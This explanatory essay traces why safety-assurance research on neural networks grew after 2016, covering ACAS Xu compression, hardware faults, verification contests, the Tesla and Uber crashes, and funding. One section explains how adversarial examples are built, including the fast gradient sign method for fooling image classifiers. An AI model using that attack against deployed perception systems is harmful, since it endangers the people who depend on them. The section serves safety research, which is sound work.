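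Computing power did not limit these controllers. The F-15's research computer used 400 MHz processors with 256 megabytes of memory each, modest even for 2006 but enough to run and train its small networks in flight. Faster processors would not have removed the roll oscillation or enabled a regulator to determine how often the system would fail. They mattered much more for tasks such as recognizing pedestrians in camera images, which required far larger networks and had no good conventional alternative.

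The later growth in assurance research began before there was an accepted way to prove neural networks safe. The number of assurance papers had been rising for three years when Hessami and Sutherland (2019) wrote, in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, that proving such systems acceptably safe in applications like autonomous vehicles is "considered impossible in the current state of the art".

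## What did faster hardware change in the questions researchers asked?

Silva Neto and colleagues attribute the growth of research on AI and safety mainly to hardware. Sensors and data processing became much more cost-effective during the 2000s and 2010s, helped by parallel processors, which do many calculations at once, and later by cloud computing. Developers could then afford to apply deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, to complex functions, including safety-critical ones.

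This explanation is plausible, but the review does not test it and supports it with a single citation, to a general article about the future of humans and AI. The explanation also covers all publications on AI and safety, not assurance papers in particular, and while cheap processors can explain why a company puts a neural network in a car, they can't explain why anyone then asks for evidence that the car is safe.

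### From rules to images

Speed did not limit the expert systems of the 1980s. In 1989, the program at the Kuosheng nuclear plant could evaluate its roughly 250 rules in less than a second. Uhrig, who reported this, proposed in the same paper that neural networks could identify the state of a plant in real time. The readings from a plant's hundreds or thousands of instruments form a pattern that changes when something goes wrong, and a network could recognize these patterns.

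Recognizing objects in photographs takes a lot of computation. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network with about 60 million weights, to sort photographs into a thousand categories. It won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips designed for video games that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. The network didn't fit in one processor's memory, so the researchers split it across both.

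AlexNet needs roughly 700 million multiplications to classify one image. A computer that managed a million a second, a reasonable speed for 1989, would have taken about 12 minutes, which is too slow to steer a car. By 2015 and 2016, Nvidia was offering computers for vehicles that could run deep networks on live camera images. The amount of computation used for training grew even faster. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations for training AlexNet and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, a language model from 2025, which is a billionfold increase in 13 years.

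The new tasks raised different questions about safety. Nobody can write down which combinations of millions of pixel values show a pedestrian, the way an engineer can write down a turbine's highest safe temperature. Researchers therefore had to ask which images the training data lacked and how far an image could change before the network misclassified it.

### A table too large for an aircraft

Too little hardware led to an assurance problem in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system either reports no conflict or advises a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Its designers divided the possible encounters between two aircraft into a grid. They then scored every action at every grid point using dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes to find the best action at each stage.

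Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the full table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing points where the scores changed little left 120 million points. With five scores at each point and four bytes per score, the table still needed 2.4 gigabytes. That fits easily on an ordinary modern computer but not on the certified computers already in aircraft. Certifying new ones is slow and expensive, so the researchers looked for a version under 120 megabytes.

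A neural network with about 600,000 weights needed only 2.4 megabytes. Its action differed from the table's at 2% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of threshold tests, differed from the table at more than 6% of the points even when they took up nearly 100 megabytes. Training the network took four days on four graphics processors.

A network could estimate the scores closely and still give the wrong advice. If the table scores a left turn at 10.0 and a right turn at 9.8, a network that swaps the two numbers is wrong by only 0.2 on each but sends the aircraft the other way. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with heavier penalties for errors that lowered the score of the best action or raised the score of another. When the table advised a turn, the network then gave the same advice 90–94% of the time, compared with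 72–74% before the change.

The network was also 50 times slower than looking up a score in the table. One evaluation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but the system might need hundreds of them every second, because it has to allow for sensor errors and for up to 30 other aircraft. The researchers solved this by dividing the table into 45 parts and training a separate network of about 11,000 weights for each. Only one network has to run at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

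The first set of small networks was less safe than the table, as 10 million simulated encounters revealed.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversed turn | Runtime relative to the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 2.7% | 1 |
| First small networks | 1.85 | 4.8% | 0.97 |
| After smoothing the training data | 1.56 | 4.4% | 0.97 |
| After also training for later adjustments | 1.45 | 3.1% | 0.97 |

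One cause was the table's penalty for ending an alert too early, which made some scores change abruptly. A small network represents smooth changes more easily, so the researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with a formula. Another cause was that the training had ignored the adjustments the collision-avoidance system makes to the scores before using them.

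Julian and colleagues conclude that the final networks outperform the table on every measure except reversals. In 10 million encounters, the final networks had about 1,451 near collisions and the table had about 1,472, a difference that could easily be chance if the two sets of simulations were independent. The simulations support the claim that the final networks are about as safe as the table, but not that they are safer. The first networks had about 1,846 near collisions, an increase over the table that is much too large to be chance.

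Compressing the table into neural networks also removed a way of checking the system. For an encounter between grid points, the table gives the scores of the nearest point, so its 120 million points contain every score it can supply. A computer could check them all against a rule such as "always alert when another aircraft is very close". The networks calculate new scores for every encounter, including those between grid points, so checking the grid points no longer covers every case. Julian and colleagues acknowledge that even millions of simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in all states, which is why other researchers set out to prove properties of such networks mathematically.

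These proofs apply only to the exact weights examined. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, describes the ACAS Xu benchmark as 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units (the units between input and output). The small networks of 2018 have 270. A proof about the benchmark therefore does not cover those networks, or any version that might be used in an aircraft.

Faster hardware only partly explains why ACAS Xu used neural networks. Fast graphics processors made it practical to train the networks, but the designers chose networks because the computers in aircraft were old and expensive to replace. With a newer certified computer, the designers could have kept the lookup table and avoided this assurance problem.

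### Can the chip be trusted?

When researchers argue about the safety of a neural network, they usually treat it as a mathematical function, but the chip that calculates the function can make mistakes. A stray particle, for instance, can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1. The effect depends greatly on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by 0.00000006, which will almost certainly do no harm. Flipping the first bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which may overwhelm every other number in the calculation.

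Engineers study such errors by deliberately causing faults and observing the results, a method called fault injection. NASA did this when it simulated false commands in its F-15. TensorFI, a tool released in 2018, injects faults into networks written with Google's TensorFlow software. It corrupts the results of chosen operations while a network runs and records whether the final answer changes.

A large network has far too many bits to test one by one. BinFI, a later tool from the same line of research, needs fewer tests because larger errors in an intermediate value usually cause larger errors in the output. If flipping a certain 0 to 1 changes the network's decision, flipping a more significant 0 in the same number probably will too. The tool can therefore look for the boundary between harmless and harmful bits by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about five tests for a 32-bit number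 instead of 32. Engineers can then protect the harmful bits. But the boundary may shift with a different input, and the relation between error sizes is only approximate.

Silva Neto and colleagues report in their review that McDermid and colleagues regard random hardware faults as one of the areas of AI assurance that can benefit most from established practice. Even so, Silva Neto and colleagues found no meaningful work on safety-critical AI in programmable logic devices, which are chips whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task. The gap was notable because these chips were already becoming more common in safety-critical equipment, and a fault in one may change the structure of the neural network running on it as well as the network's numbers.

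Specialists who met in Manchester in 1996 had already objected that commercial expert-system tools could not guarantee a response time. A simple neural network's timing is easier to assure because it does the same number of multiplications for every input, while a chain of rules can be short or long. But programs on a modern processor often share its memory, so a network may have to wait for data while another program uses that memory. An average response time is therefore not enough for a safety case. If ACAS Xu's large network needed 300 evaluations at 0.6 milliseconds each, they would take 0.18 seconds. On a computer ten times slower, they would take 1.8 seconds, and the advice would miss its one-second deadline.

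The network in the product may also differ from the one the developers trained. Julian and colleagues trained theirs in Python on graphics processors, but an aircraft would probably run a version in another language on another kind of chip. Silva Neto and colleagues point out that safety standards do not consider some common AI languages, such as Python, and recommend others, such as C++, only weakly. They also warn that an undetected error in a software library could make an unsafe network look safe. Translating the network into approved code avoids some of these problems, but engineers then have to show that the translation is faithful.

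Even a faithful translation can give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, since the format cannot store 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in a different order from ordinary processors, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on the two.

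This also affects mathematical proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest between verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, so a verifier may find an input that violates a requirement by its own calculation, while standard software running the same network gives an output that just meets it. The organizers therefore specified one version of the standard software to settle such cases. This makes the contest reproducible, but they acknowledge that the result in borderline cases still depends on the software, and a car or an aircraft may run different software.

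Some developers change the network itself to fit a small computer. One set of networks in the contest recognizes traffic signs with weights that are nearly all +1 or −1. The largest has about 1.8 million weights, which take up 0.22 megabytes at one bit each, compared with 7 megabytes in 32-bit format. It recognized 96% of German signs, 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese signs, so an argument based on the German result would not cover a car sold in China, even if the car's chip were reliable.

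### How much more could researchers check?

Faster hardware also gave researchers more ways to look for failures. If each of the 10 million encounters in the ACAS Xu study took a minute, running them back to back would take about 19 years. Simulation on that scale can detect failures too rare to show up in a few test flights. More computing power lets researchers simulate more encounters, but it does not make them more realistic.

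Verifiers try to check every input in a given range instead of a sample. Many networks use units that pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit therefore has two cases, and the 300 hidden units of an ACAS Xu benchmark network have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. As with the alarm patterns at Savannah River, no computer can try them all. Verifiers instead calculate upper and lower limits on the output that settle many combinations at once, and they split the problem into cases only where the limits are too loose. Graphics processors help because they can work on many of these cases together.

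Ten of the 13 tools listed for the 2026 contest ran on machines with a graphics processor. One of them, Vibecheck, came second. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, so computing power may also help verification indirectly, through AI that writes the verifiers. But a faulty verifier can report a proof that does not exist. The contest discourages this by deducting 150 points for a wrong result and awarding only 10 for a correct one.

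The competition for neural network verifiers grew from 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 11 teams and 30 sets in 2026 (Ladner and colleagues). The networks in the 2026 competition varied greatly in their number of parameters, meaning weights and added constants.

| Networks in the 2026 contest | Task | Parameters in each |
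|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers | Classifying small images | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Collins Aerospace networks | Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 |
| Traffic-sign networks | Recognizing road signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million |
| VGGNet-16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million |

Verifiers attempted networks of these sizes, but a network's inclusion in the contest does not mean that anyone proved anything about it. The difficulty also depends on the property being verified. For VGGNet-16, some problems allow a change to a single pixel, while others allow small changes to the whole image. A proof for single-pixel changes would be little evidence of how the network handles fog or a dirty lens, even though the network is large.

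Vision transformers give a better idea of the gap between training and verification because their design is related to that of today's language models. The two in the contest have only two or three layers because their creators made them small enough for verifiers to attempt. They classify about 60% of their test images correctly. Verifiers must determine whether the classification stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. AlexNet, from 2012, had nearly 800 times as many parameters as these transformers, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, more than two million times as many.

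VGGNet-16, the largest network in the 2026 contest, was already a benchmark in 2022. Verifiers may have become much better at handling it since then, but the largest networks they are tried on have not grown, while developers have trained far larger models. Faster hardware has made both training and verification easier, but it has helped training much more. Doubling the computing power lets developers train a larger network or use more data, whereas the number of cases to verify can double with each unit added to the network.

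Silva Neto and colleagues hope that quantum computers will eventually overcome this difficulty, though they expect large-scale use only in the long term. This seems too optimistic even for the long term, because no known quantum method solves such problems efficiently in general. The best general search method reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root, which would still leave about 10⁴⁵ steps for the 300 units of one ACAS Xu network. Better limits on the output, or networks designed to be easy to verify, are more likely to help.

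### Do the dates fit the explanation?

Research on AI and safety began to increase in 2008, four years before AlexNet, and until 2014 most of the growth was in analysts' tools and in safety functions that nobody had assessed. Deep learning in products therefore cannot have caused this growth. Cheaper sensors and ordinary computers might have, since many methods used at the time needed no special hardware.

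Assurance papers stayed at four or fewer a year until 2015, three years after AlexNet had shown what graphics processors could do. Web companies were already using similar networks by then, for example to search people's photographs, but they had little reason to write a safety case because a mislabelled photograph does not injure anyone. This suggests that computing power leads to assurance research only when someone plans to use it where errors are dangerous. The increase from 2016 fits this explanation better than a direct effect of faster chips, because it came just as computers that could run deep networks were becoming available for cars.

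Another test of whether hardware mattered is whether the assurance papers mostly concern the kinds of AI that benefited most from it. Of the 144 papers that Silva Neto and colleagues rated highly, 78 deal specifically with neural networks or deep learning, while only two explicitly develop safety-critical AI with decision trees, which need much less computation. This supports the hardware explanation, but not strongly. Only about 22% of the highly rated papers explicitly concern deep learning, the kind that depends most on fast processors. Neural networks are also harder to explain than decision trees and so need more work on assurance, and Silva Neto and colleagues suggest that researchers were following the general fashion in AI.

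Small networks, such as those in the F-15, had needed assurance long before. Faster hardware was probably necessary for cars that recognize pedestrians, and without such cars there would have been much less demand for assurance. But the timing of that demand also depended on when companies decided to put these networks on public roads and on who asked them for evidence.

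## Why did assurance research take off around 2016?

By the end of the 2010s, researchers had several reasons besides cheaper computing to ask for evidence that AI-based systems were safe. Researchers had found a disturbing weakness in neural networks, companies were putting automated driving on public roads, two crashes had killed people, and funders had set up programmes on the subject. Some of these events came too late to explain the first rise in research, since a paper published in 2016 usually reports work that began in 2015 or earlier.

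### A weakness that test scores did not reveal

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013) that they could make neural networks misclassify every image they tried by changing it so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They called the altered images adversarial examples. One of the networks was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

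They took a photograph that AlexNet recognized correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. Finding the exact smallest change is too hard, so their program minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error measured against the wrong label. In the examples they printed, AlexNet labeled every altered photograph an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

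Random changes caused far fewer errors. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. It classified none correctly after targeted changes about one sixteenth as large. A tester who used only random noise could therefore miss these failures and conclude that the network was robust.

The altered images also fooled networks they were not made for. In one experiment, changes designed for one digit-reading network caused a smaller network to misread 20% of the digits, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors. Some examples also fooled networks trained on different images. This matters for safety because engineers often guard against failure by installing a second, independently built component. Two networks that fail on the same images give less protection than their separate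 test scores suggest.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple arithmetical explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a unit multiplies each of 150,000 inputs, roughly the number of colour values in a small photograph, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Raising every input that has a positive weight by 0.007 and lowering the others by the same amount adds only 0.00007 to the sum per input, but 10.5 in total. If the direction of each change were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the sum would typically move by about 0.03. In general, changing each of n inputs by ε can shift the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights, ignoring sign. This shift grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays the same.

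Deep networks are more complicated than one sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave similarly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method changes an image x by

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the network's error on the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the error. The method then shifts every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. This takes one quick calculation instead of an expensive search, so researchers could generate adversarial examples in large numbers.

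Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with ε set to a quarter of the brightness range, a visible change that still left the digits easy to read. A maxout network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. After they included adversarial examples in its training, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error rate between 86% and 90%. When the improved network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The 17.9% error rate is for one method of attack, and other methods could produce a higher one.

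The timing fits the rise in assurance papers well. By the start of 2016, researchers had known about the weakness for two years and had been able to reproduce it with little computation for one. It also undermined the most common evidence that a neural network worked, a high score on a test set. Engineers had long known that a network might fail on inputs it had not been tested on, but now anyone with a graphics processor could demonstrate such a failure on a photograph.

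However, both papers treated adversarial examples mainly as a problem of how networks learn. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on them also reduced the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. They noted that such inputs are unlikely to occur naturally. A safety engineer would therefore still have to ask who might create one, or whether fog or a dirty lens could have a similar effect. Much of the later work stayed within machine learning. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation and lists a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations. Many such papers fall outside the counts by Silva Neto and colleagues, so adversarial examples can explain the rise in those counts only to the extent that safety specialists took up the problem or machine learning researchers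 adopted the specialists' terms.

### Automated driving before the crashes

Engineers were preparing for automated driving before 2016. SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, published its first definitions of driving automation in January 2014. The same year, 28 partners from eight countries formed AdaptIVe, a European research consortium on automated vehicles. SAE's scale now runs from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, with full automation. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed but the driver has to watch the road, while from level 3 upwards the system monitors the road.

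These plans created a need for assurance that photo search had not created. Carmakers already followed a safety standard, ISO 26262, but it was not written with machine learning in mind. A company that wanted to use a network to detect pedestrians therefore had to justify it some other way, and researchers who found one could expect an audience. Silva Neto and colleagues name self-driving vehicles as the field that has done most to bring AI into safety-critical functions.

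There is evidence that the need for a safety case did not drive this research directly. If it had, some of the research should have appeared where designers of automated cars published. Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, searched six years of papers from the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, a major conference for these designers, and found none on the safety of systems with learned components. They found only a couple at a second transport conference. The assurance papers came largely from other people, who met at other conferences and may have been responding to what carmakers were doing rather than working for them.

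### The Tesla crash of May 2016

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida. The car, which was using Autopilot, a level 2 system, drove under the truck's trailer at 74 mph without braking, and the Tesla's driver died. Investigators calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and react to each other.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It found that the design of Tesla's Autopilot contributed by allowing the car driver to stop paying attention for long periods and to use the system in ways Tesla had warned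 against.

The car's emergency braking checked for slower or stopped vehicles ahead in the same lane. The NTSB concluded in its full report that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found no defect. None of the companies it asked had designed their emergency braking to handle crossing traffic, at least up to the 2016 models. NHTSA had tried for years to develop tests for such systems, but could not validate the two crash scenarios that most resembled this one.

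The system met its specification, but the specification did not cover crossing traffic, which drivers would meet on roads where they used the system. Tesla's manual advised drivers to use Autopilot on roads with controlled entrances and exits, which have no crossing traffic, but the software did not enforce this. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to restrict automated systems to the conditions they were designed for, which engineers call the operational design domain. More accurate image recognition might have helped the car detect the truck, but better evidence that the system met its specification would not have saved the driver.

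### The Uber crash of March 2018

In the second crash, on the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable rate on a dry road, the car could have stopped in about three seconds. But the system first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It kept tracking her without correctly predicting her path. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to the investigators' documents, Uber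 had not programmed the car to recognize and react to jaywalkers.

The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the crash, and in that situation the design relied on the operator instead of using emergency braking to make the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If the brakes had responded immediately, 1.2 seconds of braking at the same rate would have reduced its speed by almost 20 mph.

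Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber switched these off during automated driving without fully replacing them. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked what the remaining operator was doing, although it had video that showed this. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had no adequate procedures for assessing risk and lacked staff with a background in safety management.

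The recommendations came closer to calling for a safety case than those made after the Tesla crash. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every developer testing automated cars on public roads, and to evaluate the assessments rather than just collect them. It asked Arizona to have experts review a developer's risk management plan before granting a permit. It also told Uber to complete a safety management system that included "safety assurance".

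The crashes could plausibly have led to research through these recommendations, because a regulator needs criteria to evaluate a safety report. But much of what went wrong in both crashes was familiar from older technology. People relied too heavily on a machine they were meant to supervise, as Uhrig had warned about expert systems in 1989. The crashes could have made the subject seem urgent, but they don't explain why many of the assurance papers study the internal workings of neural networks.

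### What the funders paid for

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, drew up its explainable AI programme in 2015. Gunning (2016) presented the programme to potential applicants on 11 August 2016 in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. In its call for proposals, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA set a deadline of 1 November and said it expected to make several awards. The research ran from 2017 to 2021.

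Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, describe the programme's goal as AI systems whose models and decisions people can understand and appropriately trust. This is not the same as assuring safety, because an explanation can satisfy a user without showing how often the system fails. But engineers who want to inspect a network need some way to interpret it, and Silva Neto and colleagues count the combination of explainable AI and inspection among the five main approaches in the assurance literature. The programme probably helped this approach more than the others.

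DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, was more directly relevant because it concerned how to assure machines with learned components. The University of York started its Assuring Autonomy International Programme in 2018. York was already a centre for this research. Kurd and Kelly had worked there fifteen years earlier, and McDermid and Habli worked there too, so the money allowed an existing group to do more rather than creating new interest.

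New workshops gave researchers more places to publish. WAISE, a workshop on safety engineering for AI, met at the SAFECOMP conference in Västerås, Sweden, in 2018. SafeAI followed in January 2019 at the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. A new workshop can increase the number of papers immediately, because its organizers have to fill a programme. This can happen without any increase in research if authors submit work they would otherwise have published under another heading. People also usually organize a workshop when they already know of enough colleagues who would attend.

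### Which causes came early enough?

The table is based on the assumption that a project is published about a year after it starts. This is optimistic for journals, where review alone can take a year. The workshop is the exception because it can publish papers on work already under way.

| Event | Date | First papers it could have prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of adversarial examples | December 2013 | About 2015 |
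| SAE's first definitions and the AdaptIVe consortium | 2014 | 2015 |
| Fast method for making adversarial examples | December 2014 | About 2016 |
| Tesla crash | May 2016 | 2017 |
| DARPA's call on explainable AI | August 2016 | 2017 |
| DARPA-funded research on explainable AI | From 2017 | 2018 |
| Uber crash | March 2018 | 2019 |
| York programme | 2018 | 2019 |
| WAISE workshop | 2018 | 2018 |

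The Tesla crash could hardly have influenced papers published in 2016. Even the NTSB learned of its circumstances only when NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 June, and by then authors would normally have submitted their papers for that September's SAFECOMP. The influential alignment paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared in June 2016, also came too late, as did DARPA's call. Only adversarial examples, the preparations for automated driving, and the hardware that made such driving feasible came early enough.

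But the first rise was small. Silva Neto and colleagues describe the wave as just beginning in 2017. The earliest SAFECOMP paper on the safety of learned components that Askarpour and colleagues list is also from 2017, and it discusses the safety case for machine learning in highly automated driving. Most assurance papers appeared later, when the Tesla crash and DARPA's money could also have had an effect. The Uber crash and the York programme could have influenced the papers of 2019 to 2021 in particular. The crashes and the funding therefore came too late to start the growth, but they may account for much of its eventual size.

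### How much growth is left to explain?

General growth in AI research accounts for some of the increase. If assurance papers had grown from four in 2015 at 40% a year, as AI preprints on arXiv did, there would have been about 30 in 2021 instead of 84. That leaves roughly two thirds of the 2021 papers unexplained, or a smaller share if the 2015 count is too low.

A second estimate uses the other groups in the review. Silva Neto and colleagues recorded 173 entries outside assurance for 2021. Assurance had made up about 22% of all entries before then, and at that share there would have been about 49 assurance papers alongside those 173. The actual number was 35 higher, so about four in ten of the 2021 assurance papers need an explanation specific to assurance.

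This figure is probably too low, because the earlier share already includes the rapid growth from 2016 to 2020, which makes the expected number for 2021 too high. Also, if companies and researchers put AI into more safety functions, papers should appear in the comparison group first and in assurance afterwards. Subtracting the comparison group's growth therefore removes part of the effect of deployment, which is one of the causes under examination. The calculation is better at showing that something specific to assurance happened than at measuring how important deployment was.

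### Did safety researchers think machine learning was moving too fast?

Askarpour and colleagues, five safety specialists at McMaster University in Canada, wrote that they had "an uneasy feeling" about how quickly developers were adopting machine learning. They hypothesized that researchers put much more effort into using it in safety-critical systems than into checking whether the results were safe. For their paper, subtitled *Results of a Survey*, they surveyed the literature rather than engineers to test whether their worry was justified.

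A review of sixteen journals and conferences in safety, software engineering and machine learning found 140 relevant papers from 2015 to 2020. Of these, 74 used machine learning to analyse safety, 38 used it to design safety-critical systems, and 36 dealt with the safety of systems that contain it, with some papers counted twice. The reviewers had expected a larger gap between the last two figures. They concluded that they would have been right before 2020, when papers on the safety of systems containing machine learning increased.

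That puts the change four years later than Silva Neto and colleagues do, but the two findings are compatible. Assurance papers could have been increasing since 2016 and still have lagged behind papers on new uses of machine learning until 2020. The sample is also small. Thirty-six papers in six years is an average of six a year, so a single busy workshop could noticeably change the result for any one year.

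The equality may be partly an artefact of the search, as Askarpour and colleagues suspected. They searched titles for words such as "safety" and "risk", which someone who designs a steering system with a neural network may never use. So they added the two transport conferences, where they searched for machine learning terms alone and found the large gap they had expected.

They also conclude that machine learning researchers tend to ignore safety, which fits less well with their own figures. Machine learning conferences and journals published 19 papers on the safety of systems with learned components, while safety conferences and journals published 15. Machine learning conferences publish far more papers overall, so safety was a much smaller part of their work. But a good share of the new research came from people who had probably never written a safety case, as one would expect if a discovery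 within machine learning had helped to start it.

An independent review, *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2020), also describes growing interest from software engineers and safety engineers. These sources don't show what practitioners in general believed, and engineers who were putting neural networks into cars may have been much less worried than the people who wrote about those networks.

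### Weighing the causes

The evidence best supports the spread of deep networks to automated driving as the main cause. It began early enough, and it explains why safety engineers got involved with deep networks several years after they had become popular. Assurance research was absent from the Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, which suggests that developers did not demand it, though their plans may still have prompted it.

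There is good evidence that adversarial examples contributed. They show why developers could not rely on a good test score alone, and they gave researchers a problem they could measure. But they probably were not enough on their own, and they do not explain some of the later research well. Among the papers that Silva Neto and colleagues rated highly, the share on reinforcement learning rose from under 6% in 2019 to more than 38% in 2022. Much of that work concerns what a machine does while it explores, which has little to do with altered photographs.

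The crashes and the funding are plausible reasons for the continued growth, though the evidence is mostly their timing. Funding very likely had some effect, because researchers who are paid to study a subject usually publish on it, but it is unclear how many of those papers would have appeared anyway. The crashes may have worked partly by influencing funders, in which case the two effects overlap and should not be added together.

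Examining the reviewed papers could settle much of this. If the crashes mattered, papers on driving should have increased faster than those on aviation or medicine from 2017, and again from 2019. If adversarial examples were the main cause, papers on image recognition should have increased in all these fields at about the same time, and the early ones should cite Szegedy and colleagues. The acknowledgements would show which papers came from funded programmes, and earlier publications would show whether those groups had worked on assurance before they were funded. Submission dates would replace the assumed one-year delay with actual delays. The review covers only 329 papers, so a small team could collect this information in a few weeks.

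## Which methods did researchers develop after 2016, and how far does each go?

Silva Neto and colleagues sort the methods in the assurance literature into five approaches. One is a safety process for the whole life of a system, which led to new standards. The others are testing a system from outside, confining it to a safety envelope, designing it to fail safely, and explaining or inspecting its inner workings. The fail-safe group contains two very different kinds of method. In one, a trusted controller takes over when a learned one is about to do something dangerous, much as a safety envelope would. In the other, a program proves mathematically what a network can and cannot do.

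Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, observe that methods that look inside a program work better for single components, while methods that use only inputs and outputs are often better for whole systems. A car's pedestrian detector may therefore need a different kind of evidence than the complete car does.

### Testing from outside

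Black-box testing only requires running a system and counting its failures, but it can take a very long time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r per hour takes about 3/r hours without a failure. For the strictest limit, 10⁻⁸ per hour, this is the 34,000 years calculated earlier.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organization RAND, applied the same rule to miles driven by self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that its cars do no worse, a developer would need 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

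One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the rule then becomes about 4.7. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet.

Peter Bishop, of the British safety consultancy Adelard, thought this made the problem look harder than it was. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will have them too. Crashes are so much more common than deaths that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles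 each. Kalra and Paddock also accept that a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate acceptable rates of injuries and crashes.

But a million miles is enough only if there are no crashes. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 and had been in 11 crashes, four of them serious enough to report to the authorities. Given four crashes in that distance, the true rate could be as high as about 700 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, compared with 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers. So Google's record did not show whether its cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

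The number of crashes may also be a poor guide to the number of deaths. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, but a self-driving car could have a different ratio. A car that reacts well to other vehicles but badly to pedestrians might crash less often and still kill more people, since airbags inside a car don't protect pedestrians like Elaine Herzberg, who was hit while crossing the road.

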